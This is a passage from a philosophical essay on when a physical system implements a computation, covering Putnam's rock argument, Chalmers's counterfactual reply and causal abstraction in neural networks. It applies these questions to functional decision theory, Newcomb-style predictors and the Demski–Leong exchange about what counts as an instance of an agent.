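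Putnam himself proposed in the 1960s that mental states are computational states of the brain. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) describes the difficulty he saw twenty years later: a brain fits so many computational descriptions that it is hard to see how one of them could be its mind.

### Labelling the rock's states

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules that fix which state follows which. Take one with two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads back to A. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B. Putnam's argument that a rock runs this automaton between 12:00 and 12:04 goes like this:

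1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. Divide the time into four one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, and define s2, s3 and s4 in the same way for the other three. Since no exact state recurs, these sets don't overlap.
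3. Say that the rock is in state a when it is in s1 or s3, and in state b when it is in s2 or s4.
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, so under this mapping it runs A, B, A, B.
5. Given the rock's exact state and everything that acts on it from outside, the laws of physics determine what it does next. Putnam concludes that being in a causes the rock to enter b.

The same argument works for other objects and other automata. If we label s1 and s2 "A" and s3 and s4 "B", the rock goes through A, A, B, B in the same four minutes. If an agent reasons through four steps and ends by cooperating, we can label the rock's states with those steps and call s4 "cooperate", though we could just as well call it "defect".

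Searle (1990) made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably block this result, but he still held that nothing counts as a symbol until an observer treats it as one.

### What the rock would have done

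Chalmers gives the standard reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He accepts that the rock goes through a, b, a, b, but denies that this is enough to implement the automaton. It must also be true that if the rock were in state a, however it got there, it would go into state b.

The rock fails this condition in two ways. First, Putnam built the mapping from what happened in the actual weather, so if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state in neither a nor b. Second, if the automaton also has states C and D, which lead to each other but which it never reaches when it starts in A, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. This is a large omission, because much of what makes something a program is what it would do in circumstances that don't arise.

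Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he thinks we would need one for it to be an objective matter whether something has a mind. So he does not object that "s1 or s3" is an unnatural state.

Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals. He objected that they depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that similarity is a vaguer notion than the one we are trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditionals need no measure of similarity because they cover all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in state a, just as the law of gravity covers all bodies and not only those in circumstances like the present ones.

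### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a slightly better equipped rock meets his condition after all. Suppose it contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whichever position someone sets it to. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the surface as the dial. We can label the combined states of clock and dial as follows:

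| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The dial is actually at 1, so the rock runs A, B, A, B. But if the rock were in any state labelled A, the clock would tick and put it in a state labelled B. If someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have gone from C to D. Every rule of the automaton now holds counterfactually. We can assume a clock that never runs out, to avoid trouble at the last tick. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, and Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain both a clock and a dial.

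Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each consists of only a few sequences of states that end in loops. If an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on what it receives, but the rock's clock advances the same way whatever the input.

Requiring a system to produce the right outputs only partly limits which programs it counts as implementing. If the system also keeps a complete record of its inputs, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and we can match that state to the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. If we add an input recorder and a dial to a machine that answers 0 to everything, it counts as implementing a program that checks whether each input is prime and then answers 0 regardless of the result. A giant lookup table might count as implementing a program in the same way.

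Chalmers's remedy is to require states with independent parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, like the symbols on the squares of a tape, and the rules fix how each value depends on the previous ones. Each item on the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. We then can't label the whole system however we like, because the label of one region can't depend on what is happening in another.

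A calculator that adds column by column meets this requirement. If an engineer changed the 1 that the units circuit carries to a 0 and touched nothing else, the tens circuit would record a 2 instead of a 3. An ordinary rock has no regions that respond to one another in this way.

The remedy still allows some false implementations. Chalmers describes a system in which every part stores the entire previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. No such system could exist for long, but he accepts that his account needs a further condition to exclude it in principle.

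Hemmo and Shenker point out that some fairly simple systems still implement more than one computation at a time under any of the proposed restrictions. Chalmers agrees, and compares such systems to a computer that runs several programs. This matters to someone who wants to know which computation is a brain's mind. An agent looking for her instances needs to know only whether her algorithm is among those a system runs, so this is a problem for her only if every system runs it.

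### Deleting what the program never uses

It may seem odd that unused states should matter, and Bishop (2002) turns this into an argument against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He imagines a robot looking at a red square, and grants for the sake of argument that running its program gives it an experience of red. The square stays in view, so the program never enters the branches that deal with other colours. He then has us delete those branches one at a time. No deletion changes anything the robot actually does, yet once they are all gone, the robot goes through a fixed series of states that we could match to a rock's by Putnam's method.

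If counterfactuals matter to experience, then at some point the robot's experience must have faded or stopped because someone deleted idle code. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the original robot has no more claim to experience than the rock.

Chalmers holds that a system that could only have run one way is a wind-up toy and not a mind. Bishop replies that a program can become just as inflexible without being damaged itself. If a robot's camera link breaks and its memory always holds the image of a red square, the robot will report red whatever is in front of it, and it seems wrong to conclude that it has lost its experience.

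However, the damaged robot would report another colour if someone changed the image in its memory, whereas the robot with the deleted branches could not. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. This reply works better for the broken camera than for the gradual deletions. Chalmers says a related argument by Tim Maudlin needs a full treatment of its own.

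An agent who only has to choose an act can avoid most of this puzzle, because she doesn't have to decide whether a program is conscious. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates her, deletes every branch the simulation didn't use, and fills the opaque box according to what the remaining program does. That program can only return "one box", but if the agent's function had returned "two boxes", the predictor would have kept different branches. The program therefore passes the covariation test as a trace of the simulation, and the agent should take one box. If a program with the same fixed steps had come about by accident, it would fail the test and she could ignore it.

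### Changing the machine or changing the arithmetic

Chalmers's condition and the covariation test both rely on counterfactuals, so they are easy to confuse. Chalmers imagines the physical system in a different state and keeps the mathematics fixed. Someone who applies the covariation test imagines that a mathematical fact is different and tries to work out what would change in the physical world as a result.

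An engineer can test the physical version on a calculator by changing an input or a carried digit and watching what happens, but no one can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337.

The two tests also give different results. Suppose someone in Tokyo keys in 2 + 2 while the calculator in Paris adds 6288 and 1048. The Tokyo calculator still implements addition by Chalmers's standard, which concerns only how it is built. But if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the Tokyo calculator would still have shown 4, so it fails the covariation test and is not an instance of the Paris calculation. The scribe's page passes the covariation test but fails Chalmers's, because it has no parts that carry out an addition.

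Someone who uses the covariation test can't give Chalmers's answer to Putnam about vagueness. Chalmers's conditionals cover many physically possible situations, and an engineer can try out a sample of them. To apply the covariation test, we have to imagine an impossible situation and decide how much else to change in it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes FDT as relying on the "closest" such world, and choosing that world requires the kind of similarity judgement that Putnam distrusted.

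### The rock and the twin

Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma reasons through four steps and her function returns "cooperate". We label the rock's states with her four steps, so that s4 stands for "cooperate". What would the rock have done in the fourth minute if her function had returned "defect"?

If we keep the mapping fixed, a different output would require the rock to be in a state labelled "defect". The state s4 is not labelled that way, so the rock would have to change, and it passes the test. But every other object also passes under some mapping, which makes the test useless to the agent. She also couldn't say how the rock would change, because we made the mapping from a run that ended in "cooperate", so it has no state labelled "defect". We would have to invent one, and we could as easily choose a warmer rock as a rock split in two.

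Alternatively, one could keep the rock fixed when supposing that the agent's output were different. Anyone who wants to match the rock to the agent's reasoning would then have to relabel s4 as "defect". The mapping always fits because its maker chooses it after seeing the reasoning it has to match. On this view the rock fails the test, which is surely the right result.

However, we can't use a rule that keeps the physical facts fixed and changes only the labels, because the twin would then fail as well. Suppose she presses a green button to cooperate and a red one to defect. The rule implies that if the function had returned "defect", she would still have pressed the green button, and we would only have described it differently. We want a rule that implies her finger would move to the red button while the rock would stay as it is. The existence of a mapping can't explain that difference,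 since the twin and the rock both have one.

Chalmers's condition could explain the difference between the twin and the rock, because the twin's brain has parts that respond to one another as the steps of the agent's reasoning require, and the rock doesn't. But then we would be using an account of implementation to find the instances and concluding afterwards that they vary together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains covariation in this order, with copies of a function varying together because they are copies of it. The covariation test would still give the right result for the twin and the rock, but we would not have needed it to tell them apart.

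Another possible explanation is that we would predict the rock and the twin in different ways. A geologist can calculate the rock's temperature at 12:03 from the sunlight and the type of stone, without knowing anything about the prisoner's dilemma. The easiest way to predict the twin is to go through the agent's own reasoning. Some attempts to define logical counterfactuals build on this idea of which facts follow from which. However, a physicist who tracked every atom in the twin's brain wouldn't need to mention the agent's function either.

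One could also allow only simple mappings. The rock's mapping is then a poor candidate, because it is little more than a list that matches physical states to steps in the agent's reasoning. Writing that list requires completing the reasoning first, so the list contains all the computing that we are supposed to find in the rock.

### Could the US economy be an instance?

MacAskill makes the same point using the US economy instead of a rock. Suppose the process underlying some part of the economy "just happened to be isomorphic" with the agent's algorithm. He argues that if the algorithm's output were different, the economy would be different too. This would probably change how good the outcome is, although it is clearly irrelevant to the agent's choice. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski agreed that a successful account must not imply that very many processes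 run very many algorithms at once, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

How worrying the example is depends on what "isomorphic" means. Suppose it means only that some mapping exists, and suppose the economy grew last quarter. Under one mapping, growth corresponds to "one box", so an agent in Newcomb's problem would think that if she took both boxes, the economy would have shrunk. Under another, growth corresponds to "two boxes", and she would think the same about taking one box. Both mappings fit equally well before she chooses, and under either one the economy would lose many billions, far more than the million dollars in the opaque box. The two would cancel out if she gave them equal weight, but she has no more reason to use equal weights than any others.

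Suppose instead that a market matches her reasoning in the way Chalmers requires. It has separate parts that influence one another as the steps of her reasoning do, it would respond correctly if someone altered any of them, and its input corresponds to hers. This market is running her algorithm, on hardware no stranger than the beads of Lewis's abacus. An agent who follows FDT and knows about the market should take it into account, just as she would a twin on a distant planet. MacAskill's charge of irrelevance then loses its force, since the market's behaviour is tied to her output as closely as the twin's is. Such a match would be an astonishing coincidence, however, because Chalmers argues that very few physical systems have the structure of any given complex automaton.

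A coincidence is much less surprising if the agent's function is very simple. Suppose that in one decision she only picks the larger of $1,000,000 and $1,000. Countless people and machines in the US economy make that comparison, and we don't need a strange mapping to see it. If the function returned "$1,000", accountants and banking software everywhere would get the same comparison wrong. So an agent who identifies herself with such a small calculation would have to imagine something close to economic chaos whenever she considers taking the smaller sum. She can avoid this by choosing a larger function that includes more of what distinguishes her, but then she has to decide how much of herself to include, as in Soares's example of the two hunters.

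### What interventions on neural networks add

Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they try to find out which algorithm a trained artificial neural network uses. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read and change any part of the network. Many use an idea called causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that changing the network has the same effects as making the matching change to the algorithm.

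Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of implementation in general. Let L be the physical system, described as a network of causes, and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. The central requirement is that

τ(the result of running L under intervention i) = the result of running H under intervention ω(i)

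for every intervention i that ω covers. It makes no difference whether we intervene on the system and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm.

The main example is a task with two pairs of pictures. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. A circuit could instead have one part that records whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. No part records whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from the other two parts. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. With this translation, the circuit counts as implementing the obvious algorithm.

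Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude the translation, because one part of the circuit helps to represent both pairs. Geiger and colleagues allow it because trained networks often spread several pieces of information over the same neurons. In one network that had learned this task, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of neurons, but they found the steps after rotating the space of neural activity, a simple linear change of coordinates. Chalmers had suspected that his requirement was too strict, citing virtual memory, where a computer moves the same item from place to place. He also showed that dropping the requirement completely would bring back the triviality problem.

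Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. If we place no limit on how complicated the translation may be, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
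- Every layer can be put into some state that leads to any given output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers typically use, which replace part of the network's activity with what it would have been on another input. The result doesn't hold if translations must be linear.

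They also ran experiments, some of which went beyond the theorem. On the task with two pairs, they trained flexible translations for a small network whose weights were still random. The network's responses to interventions matched the algorithm's predictions more than 80% of the time. They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply the name "Juana". With a flexible translation, the match was perfect even for untrained models that couldn't do the task. With linear translations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

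Both works keep mathematics fixed and change physical states, as Chalmers does, so neither settles what would happen if a function had a different output. The theorem also doesn't make a rock an instance of the agent, because the network must already give the right outputs. It is closer to a fallback claim of Putnam's, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. On the broad version of the covariation test, where A is a function, a network that already computes A is a good candidate however it does so. The theorem matters if the agent cares how the function is computed, for example if she wants to include calculators that add by columns but exclude those that count upwards. If she relies on causal abstraction to tell them apart, she must limit the translations.

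The untrained language models are more like the rock. They could not name Juana on their own, so the translation must have done at least part of the computation. An agent who searched for copies of herself by training a sufficiently flexible translation might "find" one in a network of random weights.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. In their view, even a contorted translation gives a researcher real control over the network, which is what causal explanations are for. They add that such an implementation may explain very little, and that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further learning. Sutter and colleagues tested something similar by training a translation on sentences with one set of names and trying it on sentences with another. It did badly, although their translations generally worked on new examples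 of the kind they were trained on.

This standard is useful to an agent because she has to choose before she knows her own output. The mapping for the rock ends at 12:04, so she can't use it to predict what the rock will do at 12:05. The mapping for the twin, on which a green button means "cooperate" and a red one means "defect", works just as well for games they haven't played yet. She can therefore reject the rock without deciding which physical states are natural. But a mapping that predicts well shows only that a process and her output are correlated. The correlation might come from a shared cause, as it does between smoking and cancer in the lesion example, and then the process would stay the same if her function returned something else.

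## The predictor who does not simulate the agent

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice well without simulating her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes predictors for Newcomb's problem who never examine the agent's reasoning. One has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another knows how the agent chose in the past. A third paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick it up. None of them has to be very accurate, since Lewis's threshold is only 0.5005.

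MacAskill argues that none of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it. An agent following FDT would therefore treat their success as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion example, and take both boxes. He thinks the same is true of most ways of predicting people, so the agent would take both boxes in most versions of the problem that motivates FDT. Yet the intuition in favour of one box doesn't seem to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

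### Nationality, past choices and green paint

Suppose the agent is Scottish and the predictor fills the box for every Scot. If the agent's function had returned "both boxes", she would still have been Scottish and the box would still have been full. The forecast fails the covariation test, so FDT takes both boxes.

Several commenters on the essay thought this was plainly the right choice, because a Scot gets the million either way and an English agent never gets it. One added that EDT might agree. An agent who knows her nationality and the predictor's rule already knows what is in the box, so her choice is no further evidence about it. The case therefore doesn't count against FDT in particular, at least when the agent knows how the predictor works.

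The green paint gives the same result. The predictor is influencing the agent here, and if the agent's function had given a different output despite the paint, the opaque box would still have been empty.

Forecasts based on past choices are less clear. Suppose the predictor saw the agent take one box last year. If the agent had the same function and input then as now, a different output would also have changed last year's choice, and the forecast is a trace of that earlier instance. But if the agent's input now includes the memory of last year's game, we can change today's output without changing last year's, and the forecast fails the test. It passes again if the alternatives are whole policies and the new policy also covers last year's situation.

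Demski argued in his exchange with Leong that even a mediocre predictor usually succeeds because of copies of the agent. If the agent can work out the forecast, she learns nothing new about it from her choice. If she can't, the predictor must know something about her that she doesn't, perhaps from watching her make similar decisions. This argument seems hasty. An adopted agent may not know that she was born in Scotland, and a predictor could learn that from a birth certificate without having seen her decide anything.

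Demski was fairly sympathetic to MacAskill's complaint, and agreed that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than one would like. But he doubted that its defenders should want it to take only one box against every weak predictor. He distinguished evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on her decision function. If both boxes are transparent and she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares still tell her to leave the thousand, because the forecast depends on her decision function. A problem may also be evidential without being functional, and the nationality predictor could be an example if the agent doesn't know what the forecast is based on.

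### Reasoning about code without running it

A predictor who simulates the agent passes the test easily. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to include a predictor who uses a mental model or notes on scratch paper. They grant that she is not literally implementing the agent's function, but say that if she represents it accurately, the agent in effect has a twin in her mind.

A predictor might read the agent's source code and prove, without running it, that it returns "one box". Similarly, one person might add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, while another multiplies 1,000 by 1,001 and halves the result. Both get 500,500. Whether the second person's answer would have changed if the sum had been different depends on what we choose to hold fixed. If we keep the formula, the product changes and so does her answer. If we keep the product, the formula fails and her answer stays the same. We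 faced the same choice with the device that adds negative numbers.

We have some reason to keep the formula. People use a method of proof because it doesn't prove false statements. If the code had returned "both boxes", a predictor with a sound method could not have proved that it returns "one box". On this reading, the predictor passes the test, as FDT requires.

An agent with more computing power than the predictor can work out what the predictor concluded, treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes. A predictor who reasons well will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. This is called the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, and Demski acknowledged that simple formal versions of FDT-like theories fail on it.

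In the exchange with Leong, Demski suggested that for decision theory it is practical to count any equally good way of predicting you as equally "an instance of you", whether it simulates your physics or reasons about what you would do. He added that the prediction process would then be equally conscious, and admitted that this was counterintuitive. Leong objected that someone might predict a person perfectly from high-level properties, using a model too coarse to be conscious.

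Leong's objection looks right if we imagine that the agent is a million-line program, and one line makes it take one box whenever someone offers this choice. A predictor who finds that line, and checks that nothing overrides it, knows what the agent will do. Her forecast would have been different if the line had been different, so the forecast passes the test. But the forecast contains almost nothing of the agent, and few people would say that reading one line amounts to running the program.

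For an agent who only wants to choose a box, it doesn't matter which of them is right. It matters to someone who takes one box because she might be the simulation, as Neal recommends to causal decision theorists. Leong pointed out that a predictor could simulate an agent once and use the result for a million identical players, each of whom would be very unlikely to be the simulation. Demski replied that a tiny chance is enough. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box fills a million boxes, and if she is one of the players, it costs her $1,000. Assuming she cares equally about every player's winnings, the expected gain is a thousand times the expected cost, the same ratio as with one player. But if the predictor only reads one line, the agent can't be a simulation, so this argument for taking one box no longer works. FDT's argument still applies, because the box's contents still depend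 on the function's output.

### How much dependence is enough

Let p1 be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent's function returns "one box", and p2 the probability that it is full if the function returns "both boxes". Both are probabilities under a logical counterfactual, so they ignore any correlation that a change in the output would break. Taking one box is worth p1 × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is therefore better when

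p1 − p2 > 0.001.

We can treat p1 − p2 as the degree to which the box covaries with the agent's output. It is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one whose forecast doesn't depend on the output, and −1 for one who reliably does the opposite of what the agent would like. Here are some examples:

| Predictor | Accuracy | p1 | p2 | p1 − p2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model of the agent | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | One box, by $979,000 |
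| Poor model of the agent | 51% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | One box, by $19,000 |
| Very poor model of the agent | 50.04% | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | 0.0008 | Both boxes, by $200 |
| Nationality only; the agent is Scottish | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |

The agent should ignore the nationality predictor, even though she is right about nine people in ten. The predictor with a poor model does little better than chance but still gives the agent a good reason to leave the thousand.

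An agent rarely knows exactly how a predictor made its forecast. Suppose she gives probability m to the predictor having a good model of her, and otherwise expects it to go by nationality. Then p1 − p2 is 0.98m, so taking one box is better if m is more than about 1 in 980. This limits MacAskill's claim that FDT takes both boxes in most Newcomb problems. Even if most predictors use methods like the one he describes, FDT takes both boxes only when the agent is almost certain that her predictor ignored her reasoning.

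### A fairy tale that some Scots have read

In his reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski gave an example in which even a forecast based on nationality depends a little on the agent. Suppose she is Scottish, 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale partly explains why she takes both boxes. If she took one box instead, that 10% might well do so too. Demski thought this change could be too small to alter the forecast.

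If the agent and the others learned the same argument from the tale and all still follow it, a different conclusion for her would be a different conclusion for them too. They aren't copies of her, but they share a piece of reasoning with her, as Soares's two hunters do. If the tale only gave them a liking for having two of everything, it is more like the smoking lesion, and their choices would stay the same if her function's output were different.

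If the tale taught its readers an argument, whether 10% is enough depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. If she fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the readers' choice changes that probability by 0.1, and taking one box is worth $99,000 more than taking both.

Now suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot if more than half of them take one box. The readers make a difference only if the other one-boxers make up between 40% and 50% of all Scots. If the agent knows that the figure is 70%, she should take both boxes. If she has no idea, and considers every figure from 0 to 90% equally likely, the readers have a 1 in 9 chance of determining whether the boxes are filled, so she should take one box. With that much uncertainty, she should take one box even if the group were only about a thousandth of the population.

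A voter reasons similarly when she expects people who think like her to vote if she does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. In both cases the agent has to estimate how many people share the relevant reasoning, and the covariation test gives her no way to do so.

### Can a tiny change make something an instance?

MacAskill also objects that FDT gives too much weight to small differences. Imagine a physical condition S, like the lesion, that makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Under FDT, the agent takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person looks for S and puts the money in when she finds it. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now choose one box, because there is a predictor, and he finds this arbitrary.

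A commenter replied that FDT doesn't have to switch, and that seems correct. The person would have found S no matter what the agent's function returned, so her action fails the test, just as the nationality forecast does.

In MacAskill's other version, S itself becomes more complicated, step by step, until it is a full predictor. He says that somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must turn S from a correlate into something that runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice must switch from taking both boxes to taking one. He finds it very implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

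The commenter answered that choices often change suddenly. If a hotel raises its price a penny at a time, at some point a guest will prefer the hotel next door. Demski made the same point about CDT. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's act affects the prize. A very slight change in the coin's bias can flip CDT's advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept a threshold of this kind in a blackmail problem. A blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, but she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. An agent who would refuse is therefore safe unless the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.0009, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even when she is holding the blackmail letter. If the chance is 0.0011, refusing costs $1,100 and she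 pays. (The paper prints the higher rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

These switches are harmless because they happen when the two options are almost equally good. As p1 − p2 rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011 in Newcomb's problem, taking one box goes from $100 worse to $100 better than taking both. A small physical change can sometimes cause a large change in p1 − p2, but this is no more mysterious than a calculator failing to add after one wire is cut.

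The reply does not work for a yes-or-no definition of "instance", however. Suppose the agent treats every instance as a perfect twin and everything else as unrelated to her. When a tiny change in S makes a process count as an instance, her estimate of p1 − p2 jumps from 0 to 1, and the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. MacAskill found it implausible that such a small change could make so large a difference.

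She could instead draw the line where her best choice changes, at 0.001. But if the transparent box held $100,000, the line would move to 0.1. A process with a degree of 0.05 would then be an instance of her in the first problem but not in the second, even though the process was the same. Or she could count anything with a degree other than 0 as an instance and weight it by its degree. Her choices would then be sensible, but she could make the same choices by using the degrees without classifying anything as an instance.

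Degrees are less helpful to an agent who wonders which observer she is. A predictor with a 51% success rate has a p1 − p2 of 0.02, but it is hard to see what it would mean for 2% of the agent to be in the predictor's head.

None of this shows how to find p1 and p2. MacAskill objected that without an account of the counterfactuals, FDT is only a "promissory note". Demski answered that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given, and he wasn't sure which is harder to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the other player than to infer that the two run on separate computers with no causal link. Even if so, the robot would be learning from a perfect correlation, and correlations can mislead, as the nationality predictor shows.

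### Armstrong's pragmatic version

Stuart Armstrong took up these objections in July 2026, in the post that proposed the pragmatic version of FDT. An agent using this version departs from CDT only to exploit a likely correspondence, and never has to decide when two algorithms are the same. Armstrong defines a correspondence as a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs that turns the agent's decision function into the function some other process computes. A correspondence can be partial, so two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer.

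Armstrong accepts that his agent's choice can change suddenly as predictors improve, and thinks it can change more than once. Against the nationality predictor, his agent finds no correspondence and takes both boxes. He remarks that the Scots would do best once they understood this, since the predictor would still predict that they would take one. Against a simulator, the agent takes one box. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality, and leaves with $1,001,000. The covariation test gives the same result if we apply it separately to each input, because her output for "this is real" has no effect on what the simulation does.

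Armstrong's intermediate case is a shrewd person with a good instinct for who will take one box. He sees a real connection between the agent's decision process and this person's forecast, but says his agent will usually take both boxes and the shrewd person will usually predict it. This is hard to defend with the standard payoffs, because the agent is giving up $19,000 if the connection makes p1 − p2 even 0.02. Armstrong's advice is right only if the shrewd person picks up the agent's general character and almost nothing about how this particular decision will come out.

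His procedure also gives a threshold of 0.001. Suppose the agent expects an empty box if she follows CDT, and gives probability q to a perfect correspondence between her choice and the forecast. Taking one box then has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000, so she should take one box if q is above 0.001. A small q means she doubts that the correspondence exists, but p1 − p2 can also be small because a known connection is weak.

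Armstrong distinguishes predictors who only forecast what will happen from those who, like the blackmailer, work out what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. He treats the second kind as players in a game. An agent who never pays will occasionally suffer the full damage because a blackmailer misjudged her, but Armstrong accepts this because the policy usually keeps blackmailers away. To predict her, the blackmailer needs only a reliable idea of how she responds to threats, not a copy of her.

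He also considers a predictor who fills the box for anyone who follows FDT. He says the agent should take both boxes if the predictor is responding to which algorithm the agent follows and not to the decision. A commenter on MacAskill's essay had suggested that taking one box might be right if Scotland were known for following FDT. That suggestion fits a predictor who worked out what FDT recommends, or learned it by watching FDT's followers, because she would have expected something else had the theory recommended both boxes. The advice to take both boxes fits a predictor who simply likes the theory and would have filled the box whatever it recommended.

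To tell such predictors apart, Armstrong recommends ordinary investigation, including randomised trials. An experimenter could pick half of a group at random, persuade them to change how they choose, and see whether the forecasts change too. If the predictor relied on a gene, they would not, because persuasion doesn't alter genes. The experiment gives evidence about the same dependence as the covariation test, though it is not that test, because it doesn't change any logical facts. Armstrong applies much the same standard to a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. He says his agent ignores the gene because, before taking it into account, she would need a case in which someone saw it change with the decision.

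## The box and the asteroid known to match the agent's choice

An agent may know that something matches her choice without knowing why. In April 2019 Leong posted a question, *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* (anthropics is reasoning about which observer one might be). The first answer led to an exchange with Demski, in which Leong tried to describe a process that varies with the agent from her point of view but contains no part of her.

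### A box that cannot change its answer

Suppose an agent has to answer a question with "true" or "false", and a source she trusts tells her that the answer printed by a closed box will match hers. The box contains a device that will print the same answer whatever happens, but she doesn't know whether that answer is "true" or "false". If she answers "true", she should expect the box to print "true", and likewise for "false". From her point of view, the box's answer therefore varies with hers, even though the box computes nothing.

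Leong added that the box doesn't need to receive the agent's question. The source could tell a second person, working on a different problem, that the same box matches his answer too. If this kind of link made the box a copy, the box would have the experiences of two people at once.

Demski thought that the agent must be somewhere in the box's computation or its past, but not that the box was a copy of the agent. Leong replied that the agent is in neither the box's computation nor its past. It is only in the past of the predictor who vouches for the box.

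Demski then asked how anyone could reliably put an agent in this position. Perhaps the box happens to hold the right answer, the source makes a lucky guess, and the agent trusts the source for no good reason. In that case her expectations come true, but she has a poor picture of the world, and anyone can produce odd verdicts by giving an agent odd beliefs. Leong thought it was enough that an agent might end up in this position. He also suggested that she could come to trust the predictor by reading its source code after it had run.

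Demski drew his answer from this suggestion. Suppose the code simulates the agent and then picks a box to match her choice. If her function had returned "false", the predictor would have picked the other box. So the choice of box varies with her output, and the process that makes this choice contains a copy of her.

Demski's answer also leads to good decisions. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against whichever of two boxes the predictor selects, and one box always cooperates while the other always defects. If her function returns "cooperate", the predictor selects the cooperating box and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", she gets $1,000. She should cooperate, as she would with a twin, even though neither box can respond to her.

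### The asteroid

Leong accepted the point and made the case harder. In the new version, the agent never sees the predictor's code. She reads only the code of a second program, the Truth Tester, which has checked that the predictor is accurate. The predictor tells her that the direction she is about to turn her head corresponds perfectly to the orbit of a particular asteroid.

Suppose the asteroid is called Bruno, and the rule is that she turns left if Bruno is moving towards the Sun and right if it is moving away. She doesn't know which way Bruno is moving.

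Demski admitted that the case "does appear to present some difficulty for me". He first tried the answer he had given about the box. The agent can reasonably suspect that the predictor worked out which way she would turn and then looked for an asteroid to fit, or that it started with the asteroid and then chose the rule. Either would be easy, and far more plausible than an asteroid mirroring her thoughts. In a list of a thousand asteroids, about half are moving towards the Sun at any moment.

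However, the agent has already heard the name and the rule. If she learned she was going to turn right, she would conclude that Bruno is moving away from the Sun, not that the predictor had named some other asteroid. Demski noticed the same difficulty with the box, since the agent is already looking at the one the predictor chose. At first he thought that what she should expect on learning her choice must differ from what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise. Then he had doubts, because an agent who doesn't yet know what she will do only suspects that some mapping exists between asteroids and actions, and has no reason to tie a particular asteroid to a particular action. He still didn't know which sense of "varies with" would guarantee a copy of him in the history of an event.

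### Three claims about the asteroid

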